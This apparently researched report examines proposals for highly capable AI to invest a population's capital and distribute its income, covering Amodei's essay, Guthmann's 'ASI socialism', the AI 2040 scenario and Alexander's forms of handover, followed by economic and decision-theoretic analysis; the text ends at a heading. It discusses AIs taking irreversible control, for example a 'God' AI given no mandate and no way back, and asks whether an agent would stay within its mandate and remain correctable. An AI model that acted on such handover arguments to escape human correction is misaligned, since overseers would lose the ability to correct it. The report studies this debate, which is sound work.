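# Whether a super-rational agent acting for everyone could manage a population's investment and distribute its wealth

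## What is proposed, and by whom

Since about 2024, several people who build or write about artificial intelligence have raised the idea of having very capable AI run a population's investments and share out the proceeds. A few recommend it, while others only list it among the ways a very rich economy might work. The suggestions appear in essays, a long scenario and a forum post, and they differ on who would own what and whether anyone could change their mind later.

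The agent would have two jobs, investing and distributing. Investing means setting aside part of what people could consume now to make something that produces more later, such as a factory, a power line or a trained AI model. Economists call the stock of such things capital, a term that covers everything productive apart from labour. Distributing means deciding who receives the resulting income.

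No single person or institution manages all of a population's investment or distributes all of its wealth today. Households with savings accounts let their banks choose the borrowers. Pension funds and index funds buy shares for millions of members, firms reinvest their profits, and venture investors back companies too young for the stock market. Governments build roads and pay for research, and some also run a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or directly to citizens. Much of the distribution happens without anyone deciding on it, as asset owners collect dividends, rent or interest and workers collect wages. Governments tax part of this income and spend it on pensions, benefits and public services.

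A single agent doing both jobs would choose between a chip factory in Arizona and an irrigation scheme in Punjab, and then decide whether the income went to the old, the sick, people living near the factory or everyone equally. Today, an investor who backs a bad project loses money, and a government that distributes income in a way voters hate loses office. Neither check would apply automatically to a single agent, so somebody would have to design replacements.

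A principal is a person or group for whom an agent acts, as a lawyer acts for a client. A multilateral agent acts for many principals at once, whose interests and beliefs may conflict. The phrase "super-rational multilateral agent" has no standard definition. In this report it means an agent that reasons better than any person or institution and acts for all members of a population, whether one country or the whole world. "The allocator" means such an agent when it invests the population's capital and distributes the proceeds. Its mandate consists of the goals, limits and procedures that people give it. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its principals intend. In a handover, people deliberately let AI direct matters they now decide themselves, whereas in a takeover the AI assumes control without their permission.

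*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is still a fair guide to how capable an AI the proposals have in mind. It describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, able to work alone on tasks for weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. "One agent" could therefore be a very large workforce, counted as one because all the copies serve a single mandate.

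### Why ownership of capital becomes the question

People can live with very unequal ownership of capital as long as most income comes from work, as it does in rich countries. The capital share there, the part of national income that goes to owners rather than workers, has ranged from 20 to 40 percent. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask what happens if machines can do all the work. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book on inequality, which argued that wealth concentrates from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

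The difference depends on how well capital can replace labour. If production needs people, each additional machine is less useful than the last, just as a carpenter gets little out of a third hammer. Accumulating capital then lowers the return to owners and raises wages by making each worker more valuable, so accumulation by the rich corrects itself. Economists call capital and labour gross complements in this case. If machines can do the work without people, an extra machine stays nearly as useful as the last one, and the owners' share of income grows as capital accumulates. Capital and labour are then gross substitutes.

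A standard textbook formula makes the condition exact. Write K for capital per worker and σ for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. The ratio of capital income to labour income then changes in proportion to K raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative and accumulation shrinks the owners' share; when σ is above 1 it grows. Take an economy where capital earns 30 percent of income, and let capital per worker rise tenfold. With σ at 0.5 the capital share drops to about 4 percent. With σ at 2 it climbs to about 58 percent, and another tenfold increase brings it to 81. (These values of σ are for illustration and estimate nothing.)

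The evidence so far favours the view that capital and labour are complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would be odd if labour were not the bottleneck. Yet they predict that this relation will reverse, though it has held for as long as anyone has measured it. They reason that full automation would be enormously valuable and that developers are on course to achieve it. Their forecast depends heavily on automation being full, because if AI makes everything cheap except a few important services that still need people, demand for those people soars, and labour's share of income could go up.

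If the flip happens, income inequality would drift towards the level of wealth inequality, which is far greater. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth. Houses make up roughly half the wealth of the poorer half, and cheap houses are of little use in automated production. If everybody saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, Trammell and Patel expect the income Gini to settle at around 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

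But people save at different rates, which turns high inequality into rising inequality. If two owners start with equal capital and both earn 20 percent a year, but one reinvests nine tenths of the income and the other half, their fortunes grow at 18 and 10 percent. After thirty years the first owns about eight times as much as the second, and nothing narrows the gap, because accumulation no longer drives down returns. Rich people also have access to better investments. Private companies, which small savers can rarely buy into, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. On this argument, nearly everything eventually belongs to those who were rich at the time of the transition and kept saving, or to their heirs.

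The spiral depends on property rights staying secure for generations and on governments not intervening. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might also give small savers access to investments now reserved for large savers, but they think the gap in returns is unlikely to close entirely.

Their remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because capital can move abroad. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an investor who sends all new investment to a lower-tax country will have twice as much there as in the original country after around a decade. At 100 percent, this takes a year or less. They come close to proposing a single allocator but do not. Large pools of capital earn more than small ones, so a single pool would be efficient, and if nobody cared about spreading ownership, they write, "we might as well go fully communist" and share the proceeds equally.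 They do care about spreading ownership, because owning the means of production is a form of power. Public funds and universal basic capital, a scheme that gives every person income-earning assets of their own, address the same concern without a single manager.

### An economy run by AI systems

The earliest proposal is only a tentative suggestion. Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers what happens once AI is so good and so cheap that people can no longer earn a living by comparative advantage, that is, by doing whatever they are least bad at. He suggests that a large universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be part of the answer. Another possibility is a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give resources to people based on what the systems judge it makes sense to reward in them. Those judgements would ultimately rest on human values.

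This is a rough version of such an allocator. AI systems would invest through a market among themselves rather than through one planner. The distribution could be unequal, since the systems would reward some things in people and not others. Amodei leaves open who would own the AI systems and what people could do if they disliked the rewards. He adds that every option on the list has many possible problems and would need a lot of trial and error.

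Critics have recently paid much attention to the passage. In late November 2026, after the news site Axios reported on a view inside Anthropic that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, Amodei publicly rejected handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the rejection consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disagrees and calls support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other leaders at Anthropic. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reads the 2024 essay as a picture of loving, paternalistic machines that do everything essential while people collect the benefits. The passage is only a few sentences in a list of options, so it is weak evidence of a plan, but it does show that the head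 of a leading AI company thought the arrangement worth listing.

### Cede the capital first, then cede control

Guthmann (2026) would prefer that nobody build artificial superintelligence (ASI). *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, Guthmann's forum post from August, proposes what to do if it is coming anyway. Just before it arrives, people would give long-term control of capital to the state, which would then hand that control to the ASI under a constitution that requires equal distribution. The ASI could use markets or not, and could even simulate a kind of capitalism among its own sub-agents, but people would have no part in that. Its goal would be to give everyone good and roughly equal lives.

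The post compares this to gorillas in a zoo, whose keepers give them a fixed amount of food and otherwise leave them alone. Nobody who cares about the gorillas' welfare gives the strongest one more bananas. The comparison illustrates Guthmann's point that societies tolerate unequal pay because it gets people to produce things. Once people produce nothing that matters, that reason no longer applies, and abundance makes much of the resulting inefficiency tolerable.

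Guthmann argues for seizing the capital before superintelligence exists because the first superintelligence might not simply do as it likes. It might be corrigible, meaning that it accepts direction and correction, and its owner could then use it for their own goals. Guthmann wants that owner to be the public, and also thinks that redistribution on this scale would be improbable once superintelligence exists.

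The commenter Ryan-Baylon replied that this resembled no socialism anyone has defended and looked more like "enlightened despotism by an incontestable ruler". Ryan-Baylon also objected to the reasoning that a problem exists because information is missing, a superintelligence has that information by definition, and so the problem goes away. Fair distribution might not be a problem of missing information. Guthmann conceded using "socialism" loosely and made a narrower claim instead, that wealth held before superintelligence is a poor reason for some people to have more control after it. That claim is much easier to defend and does not require an allocator.

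The plan is weakest in its middle stage, when a government would hold every productive asset for some period. Guthmann has no firm view on corruption or internal politics, and does not specify in the post which state this would be or what other states would be doing meanwhile. Guthmann calls the plan half-baked and says the same of the current course.

### *AI 2040*

The most detailed version is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries track down almost all AI chips, move them into data centres that each side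 can inspect, and let AI advance to about the level of top human geniuses by the mid-2030s. They then pause at that level and use those systems to work on alignment.

In the scenario, distribution starts well before any handover. When AI can take most office jobs, voters bring in a "citizen's dividend", a payment to everyone that rises with the supply of computing power. It begins at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the steep fall in prices. Those figures depend on the whole economy growing at double-digit and even triple-digit yearly rates. Companies go on training AI and using it for business, so at this stage there are still taxpayers, owners and elected governments, and there is no allocator.

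In the scenario, people hand the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned. The AIs get the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that they can refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. Human leaders keep the policy layer, meaning day-to-day decisions. Alexander expects each country either to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. He expects the AIs then to settle conflicts by bargaining among themselves, in ways that people could not follow. The scenario therefore has many agents with different principals, and the bargain they reach takes the place of a single agent acting for everyone.

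Capital comes up again in the epilogue, which is about resources in space. Denkenberger, another commenter on Guthmann's post, describes the idea as giving everyone an equal share of all the space humanity could ever reach and letting them sell it. Very roughly, each person would get an Earth-sized piece of a swarm of solar collectors around the sun, a star in the Milky Way, and a galaxy. People who care about the distant future could buy stars from people who would rather have something sooner.

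*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes more of the design and argues against it. The supplement on space governance suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, and also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium and so on. The epilogue suggests setting aside a tenth for people who behaved altruistically. Since holders can trade their claims for assets on Earth, people who were rich before the transition end up with much of the cosmos. The essay compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It proposes a share that nobody can sell, pledge or lease away.

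The comparison is apt but limited. Many Russians sold because they were poor and had little idea what the vouchers were worth, but someone living on the citizen's dividend with an AI adviser need not be poor or uninformed. A ban on sales would also block trades that both sides want. Still, the dispute shows that equal tradable shares make the starting point equal and then leave investment to the owners, so they are as much an alternative to the allocator as a version of it.

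They also assume that a claim to a galaxy would be respected. *On Owning Galaxies*, another forum essay, attributes the belief that property rights will survive superintelligence to a lack of imagination. Somebody would have to enforce the claims over enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* takes up a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement to enforce them through a requirement on every probe sent to settle space.

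### Alexander's five forms of handover

In October 2026 Alexander defended the general idea in the essay "Against Against Handover". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, the essay separates two views that critics confuse. Successionism holds that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverism puts human interests first and holds that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible.

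Parekh lists the essay's five forms as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Night watchman" is an old term in political theory for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. The handover in *AI 2040* is close to this form, because the AIs guard the weapons and people go on governing. An agent of that kind would have no role in deciding where to build factories or who gets the income.

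"God" is at the other end. If people build a godlike AI and are satisfied that it is fully aligned, Alexander would let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and he suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". That would cover investment and distribution along with everything else. Teslo (2026) quotes the passage in *Handing over humanity* and thinks the promised utopia is closer to a dystopia. Unusually for an allocator, this agent would have almost no mandate. People would check its character beforehand and then give it no instructions about shares, savings or limits.

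Support for handover is hard to measure. Teslo's impression, from a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco, is that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies supports it, and that support is higher in core roles inside them. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have both publicly opposed it. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* takes a more modest position. It predicts that any attempt to find consensus across people's different values would be "a complete mess", and therefore proposes giving the AIs only minimal and conservative goals.

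### How the versions differ

| Version | Who owns the capital | Who sets the goal | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's economy of AI systems | Left open | The AI systems, by a judgement derived from human values | Left open |
| Guthmann's ASI socialism | The state, then the superintelligence | People, once, in a constitution of equal distribution | The plan includes no way back |
| *AI 2040* | Private owners; later everyone, through equal shares they can sell | Governments, companies and individuals; their AIs bargain over conflicts | Yes until about 2040; after that the AIs hold the final say over force |
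| Alexander's "God" | Left open | The AI | The prompt reserves no way back |

Only Guthmann explicitly gives both jobs to a single agent. Alexander's "God" would presumably do both, Amodei's sketch splits them among many systems, and *AI 2040* leaves most of the investing to owners. The last column matters more than its vague entries suggest, because a mistake in the mandate that people can correct after a year does little harm compared with one they cannot correct. Only *AI 2040* includes years of checks on the AIs before anything irreversible happens, and even those end with people judging that the AIs have passed.

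For all their differences, the proposals take much the same things for granted once AI has real control over capital and income. In the order in which an allocator would run into them, they are:

1. Better reasoning leads to better decisions about capital, and the shortcomings of today's investors and governments come largely from reasoning badly.
2. The wishes of millions or billions of principals can be combined into one objective that the agent can act on.
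3. The agent can find out where capital is worth most, with or without the prices that owners and traders now produce.
4. It can settle how much people should consume now and how much to invest for later, including for people not yet born.
5. There is a defensible way to divide the output, whether in equal parts, by need or by what an AI thinks worth rewarding.
6. The agent will keep to its mandate when it is more capable than anyone checking it.
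7. People can still question, correct or dismiss it, or else will be safe without that power.
8. One agent can serve people who disagree about what makes a life good, without quietly choosing among them.

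## What better reasoning would and would not add

All of these proposals rest on the hope that an agent that reasons better would also invest and distribute better. But "super-rational" can mean three different improvements. The agent's choices could be more consistent with one another, its beliefs could be more accurate, or it could be superrational in the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter's sense, which concerns cooperation. Each would help with a different part of an allocator's work, but all three take the agent's goals as given.

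### Consistent choice

In the standard theory of consistent choice under uncertainty, an agent should maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines this as the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each. The formula is EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o and u(o) measures how much the agent prefers it. A project with a 60 percent chance of a utility of 100 and a 40 percent chance of zero has an expected utility of 60, so the agent should choose it over a guaranteed utility of 50.

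One argument for choosing like this is that people who don't can be led to lose money through trades they prefer. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because prestige matters more than a small raise. But the larger raise from $5,000 to $6,000 matters more than prestige, so the professor also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

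A professor with foresight would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the full professorship alone. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and after another refusal, for the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards. At the last offer, the professor would take the assistant post, so the second offer is a choice between associate and assistant, and the professor would choose associate. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up as an associate professor. The professor would rather be a full professor with $20 less, and so pays to keep the full professorship.

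A government could lose public money in the same way if it preferred a wind farm to a gas plant, a gas plant to a reactor, and a reactor to a wind farm, and paid a cancellation fee each time it switched. An allocator with consistent preferences would pick one project and build it.

Expected utility theory follows from four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same third option into two gambles must not reverse their order (independence), and a small enough change in probabilities must not overturn a strict preference (continuity). Gustafsson finds convincing money-pump arguments for all of these except continuity, where the argument almost works. Other writers deny that an agent with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped. The dispute matters because an allocator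 with complete preferences must have a view on every trade-off, such as whether to fund a cathedral or a cancer ward.

None of the four conditions restricts what the agent wants, so an allocator that gave the whole national income to one family could meet them all. Naudé (2022) observes in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI and mainstream economics share this theory of the rational agent, and that economists have tended to assume away the hard parts of decision-making. AI researchers still face the problem of setting the agent's utility function.

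### More accurate beliefs

Better forecasts are probably the most valuable of the three improvements for investment. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 300 if it works. Investors who put the chance of success at 30 percent expect 90 back and turn it down. If the true chance is 50 percent, an allocator that knows this expects 150 back and funds it. Across thousands of projects, such differences would make the population much richer.

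However, forecasts cannot determine what the project is for. Two allocators could agree on how much power a dam will generate and how many homes it will flood, and still disagree on whether to build it.

They also don't settle how much to gamble. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Naudé retells, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises to come back with a million dollars. If the wallet holds $10, handing it over has the higher expected value as long as the chance that the mugger keeps the promise is above one in 100,000. An allocator in charge of everyone's savings would face the same problem with many projects that have a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. It could cap how much any outcome counts or ignore very small probabilities. Either rule is a decision about risking other people's money, and somebody has to write it into the mandate.

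### Hofstadter's superrationality

The "super" in "super-rational" is misleading. As Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), it means inclusive, as in "superorganism", and does not refer to extraordinary powers of reasoning.

*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints a 1983 magazine column about a game with twenty friends. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and that single choice was paired with the choice of each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, but whatever the others did, each player would earn more by choosing D.

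Hofstadter thought the rational answer was C. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if reason alone determines the answer in the game, all twenty players must reach the same one. Either they all choose C and get $57 each, or they all choose D and get $19 each, so C is better. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

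Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Even the cooperators mostly had other reasons for their choice. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to be named as a defector in an international journal.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily have helped. In a variant by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, each of twenty people can push a button and get $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. A player who suspects that one of the others might waver begins to waver too, then realises that everyone must be having the same thought. Refraining stops being worthwhile once each of the other players has more than about an 11 percent chance of pushing. Hofstadter suspected that sharp logicians would reach this point faster than "amiable slowpokes".

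More accurate beliefs can also weaken an agent's reasons to cooperate, unless it commits itself before it learns what others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who tells each player, almost infallibly, what the others will answer. A player's own choice then gives no further evidence about theirs, so the case for cooperating disappears and everyone ends up worse off than if they had not been told. Real players show a similar pattern. In an experiment by Shafir and Tversky that Oesterheld cites, people playing a two-person version defected 97 percent of the time when they knew the other had defected, 84 percent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 63 percent when they knew neither. Superrational reasoning would produce this pattern too, though it is usually explained as irrationality.

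Many philosophers reject the whole argument. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about, and one player's cooperating doesn't affect what the other nineteen choose, so on this theory defecting is right. No experiment can settle this, because if someone earns money by cooperating with an exact copy of themselves, a causal decision theorist will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway.

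### Four people and a shared investment

An allocator can avoid most of this. Suppose four people hold 20 each. Any of them can pay into a joint investment, which multiplies the money by 1.6, and the four share the result equally, including anyone who paid in nothing. Each unit paid in therefore returns 0.4 to every member of the group, and someone who contributes c ends up with

20 − c + 0.4 × (total contributions).

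If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20. If all contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each gets 32. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and all four get 24 each, but the free rider also keeps the original 20 and ends up with 44.

An ordinary egoist contributes nothing, because each unit costs 1 and brings back 0.4 whatever the others do. Four egoists end up with 20 each. A superrational player who believes the others reason the same way treats the decision as one for all four. Each unit then costs 1 and brings back four times 0.4, or 1.6, so the player contributes everything. Four such players get 32 each, but a single one grouped with three egoists gets 8, while each egoist gets 28.

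An agent that can commit everyone takes 20 from each person, invests the total of 80 and pays each person 32. Nobody has to be altruistic, trust the others or have a view on decision theory. A common agent therefore secures cooperation even if the people it acts for aren't superrational. Governments already do this when they tax people to build roads, so it doesn't require a superintelligence.

The agent needs everyone to be bound. Four egoists would all vote for it if a single refusal would block it, because each prefers 32 to 20. But if it could go ahead with three members, each would rather be the one who stays out and gets 44. The free-rider problem therefore returns when people decide whether to join, and something other than the agent's intelligence has to solve it, such as a law or a constitution.

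The rules of the game also require all four players to share the proceeds equally, whereas an allocator would have to decide how to divide them. It could instead invest the 80 and give the entire 128 to one person. Researchers have used such games to test how an AI might redistribute the proceeds, but people have to supply the rule for judging a good division.

### When several allocators meet

Superrationality becomes relevant again if there are several powerful agents, each serving a different population. For example, the four players could be the allocators of four countries, and the investment could be a system for detecting new diseases. Each allocator could commit only its own people to the investment. The AIs in *AI 2040*, which bargain on behalf of different countries and companies, would be in a similar position.

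Oesterheld made an argument of the same form about agents in parts of the universe that can never affect each other. Suppose n agents reason alike, so that they all make the same choice. Each can produce either a benefit b for its own goals or a benefit B for each of k randomly chosen members of the group. If they all help themselves, each gets b. If they all help others, each has a k/n chance of benefiting from any one agent's choice, so it can expect n × (k/n) × B = kB. Helping others is better whenever kB is greater than b, and the agent's own goals get no special priority.

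Real situations are less symmetrical, so Oesterheld looks for a shared objective that all the agents could adopt. One modest condition is that if every agent likes one prospect at least as much as another, the shared objective should rank it at least as high. A theorem going back to the economist John Harsanyi shows that the objective must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, u* = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ. Choosing the weights is a separate problem, but Oesterheld argues that they should be impartial and the same for everyone.

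Favouritism wastes opportunities for mutual gain. Suppose two allocators each count the other's goals at 80 percent of their own, and each must choose between 10 for itself and 12 for the other. Since 0.8 × 12 is 9.6, both take the 10. If they weighted both sets of goals equally, each would choose the 12 for the other, and both would end up with 12. Oesterheld is moderately confident that every biased compromise misses gains like these, but offers no formal proof.

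The weak point is the assumption that the agents reason alike. In the four-player game, a player who contributes 20 gets only 8 back directly, a loss of 12. If contributing also raises the probability that each of the other three contributes by r, the player's expected return rises by 3 × 8 × r, or 24r. This exceeds the loss only if r is above one half, which is a lot to expect of strangers. Oesterheld avoids this problem by considering a much larger group. Among a billion agents, if one agent's cooperation raises each other agent's probability of cooperating by just 1 percentage point, there will be about 10 million more cooperators on average.

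Earth has no such numbers, so Oesterheld concludes that superrationality rarely applies here and that repeated dealings and ordinary reciprocity do more for cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper, says in its *Overview* of later work on the idea that the topic is not currently one of its research priorities.

AI systems might be an exception, since two countries could run their allocators on copies of the same model, which would be far more alike than Hofstadter's friends were. Different mandates and training could still lead the copies to different decisions, so neither country should risk its savings on the resemblance. Agents that can inspect each other's code don't need to be alike to cooperate. Each can adopt a program that cooperates only if it can establish that the other will too.

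Superrationality has a more serious gap as a basis for sharing wealth, because it gives an agent reasons to help only those who reason superrationally themselves. That leaves out young children, animals and the many philosophers who accept causal decision theory. Oesterheld cares about all of them, but on other grounds. Superrationality is a better way for an agent to pursue the goals it already has. Oesterheld compares this to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a good Catholic to avoid punishment but whose underlying goal is still selfish.

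### Goods that everyone values a little

A common agent could be most useful for things that nearly everyone wants slightly and nobody will pay for alone. In *Moral Public Goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, each noble 10,000 times as rich as a peasant. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. A noble therefore values giving a coin away at a hundredth of the value of keeping it, and no noble gives. If a tax takes one coin from every noble, however, the peasants gain a thousand coins. Each noble values that at ten times the coin they lose, so every noble votes for the tax.

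The argument for redistribution applies to people with a wide range of generosity, although one reader objected that it only works for those just charitable enough to support redistribution but not charitable enough to give. With a thousand nobles, the most generous noble who would refuse to give alone can care a thousand times as much about others as the least generous who would vote for a small tax. Another reader asked why countries do so little to coordinate foreign aid if the theory is right, but later admitted to having forgotten the World Bank. Christiano thinks the argument supports taxes of around 50 percent, far less than it would take to equalize all incomes.

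Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies the idea to a very rich future. In its main example, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them and three ways to spend it. The first dollars a person spends on basics, such as food and shelter, matter a lot, but each further dollar adds less. Spending on personal projects, such as simulations of oneself, benefits only the buyer, but each dollar adds as much as the last. Everyone values shared goods, such as new flourishing civilisations, but each person values a dollar spent on them five billion times less than a dollar spent on their own projects. Each person's utility is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g, where x is their spending on basics, y is their spending on personal projects and g is everyone's total spending on shared goods.

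| Who decides | Basics | Personal projects | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When people act together, everyone else matches each dollar a person gives, so in a population of ten billion, shared goods become ten billion times cheaper for each person. If there were fewer than five billion people, even perfect coordination would leave these goods unfunded. Forethought concludes that power should be spread widely, under governments that can tax people for shared goods.

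Two equally intelligent allocators could produce the first and last rows of the table if they had different mandates. One that maximised the sum of everybody's utility would choose exactly what the ten billion people choose together. If an allocator served a single owner, it would spend $400 on that owner's basics and the rest on their simulations.

The result also depends on the shape of people's preferences. If personal projects lose value as people buy more of them, a single owner reaches the less valuable ones sooner than ten billion separate people do, and so may spend more on shared goods than they would. For many such preferences, but not all, people acting together still spend the most on shared goods. Suppose 100 people have a total wealth of 1,000, and each wants exactly 1 for personal use before caring about anything else. A single owner would spend 999 on shared goods, whereas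 the hundred acting together would spend 900. And if people devote a fixed share of their income to shared goods at any price, which Forethought thinks resembles how they behave today, neither coordination nor the spread of wealth changes the total spent on those goods.

People could try to make such deals by contract, without a government or an allocator. Forethought models a contract in which 1,000 people may each pledge $1 to a shared good, and each values a dollar spent on it at 1 percent of a dollar spent on their own projects. The contract takes effect if 90 percent sign. Everyone who pays would then get $9 of value, but each person also hopes that enough others will sign without them, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. Better technology might make this worse, since people could avoid paying by altering their own minds to stop caring about the good. Forethought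 therefore prefers taxation for now, while accepting that taxes make some people pay for things they don't value.

Popular causes are not always good ones, either. People might, for example, agree to punish wrongdoers excessively. They might also prefer to pool their money within a nation. Someone who values a benefit to their own country 100 times as much as one to the world would do better in a pact with a billion compatriots than in one with all ten billion people, so separate national allocators could leave the most widely shared goods unfunded.

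## Combining many people's wishes into one objective

The four players in the shared investment all wanted more money, and the rules fixed how they would split it. The people an allocator acts for would want different things, such as a hospital in one town and a railway in another. The allocator would therefore need a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole population based on how well each person fares. The best-known argument about what form this function should take is John Harsanyi's theorem, which Oesterheld applied to bargains between agents.

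### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about options with uncertain outcomes, which include nearly all investments. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, it takes a fixed population and has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of options from better to worse obeys expected utility theory.
2. The ranking for the population as a whole obeys it too.
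3. If one option is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. (This is a version of the Pareto principle.)

The overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Oesterheld's shared objective, with a positive weight for every person. These weights, called Pareto weights, determine how much each person's utility counts.

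In rough outline, the proof starts from the third premise, which says that two options are equally good overall if each person's expected utility is the same under both. Overall value can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two options gives each person the average of their expected utilities under the two. By the second premise, the overall value of the coin toss must also be the average of the two options' overall values. A rule that preserves averages like this has to be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities.

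The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Suppose two people need the only dialysis machine equally badly. On a weighted sum that counts them equally, tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as giving it to one of them, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Amartya Sen and John Weymark had a different objection. They saw no reason why the theorem's utilities, which come from how a person ranks gambles, should measure well-being. Greaves thinks this dispute is mostly about words, because "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one.

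### The missing common scale

The three premises don't determine the weights. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which choices they represent. Suppose Alice gets 3 more units of utility from the hospital than from the railway, and Bob gets 2 more from the railway. The plain sum favours the hospital. If Bob's utilities are all multiplied by ten, he still makes the same choices, but the sum now favours the railway by 20 to 3. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until Alice's and Bob's utilities are measured in units of the same size.

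Even if an allocator could predict every choice Alice and Bob would ever make, under any odds, it could not tell from those choices whether the hospital matters more to Alice than the railway does to Bob.

Harsanyi believed that people can compare the utilities of different people and do so all the time. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. This person is comparing how much each friend would gain, and maximizing a sum of utilities requires only such comparisons of differences. A rule that puts the worst-off person first requires comparing levels of utility instead, because it has to identify that person.

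Harsanyi proposed that the same psychological laws govern everyone. If so, one function V(A, R) gives the utility that a person with characteristics R would get from resources A. Nobody knows V, so people estimate it, and they make larger mistakes about people from other cultures. Harsanyi admitted that some comparisons may be impossible because, for example, there may be no way to tell whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or only deceive themselves. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparing utility between people and suggests a unit, the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive.

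A very capable AI could estimate V far more accurately than a person with a spare ticket, but somebody would first have to choose the scale for measuring it. If Alice feels everything intensely and Bob feels little but has firm wishes, a scale based on feelings favours Alice, while one based on wishes may not.

### Three ways to set the weights

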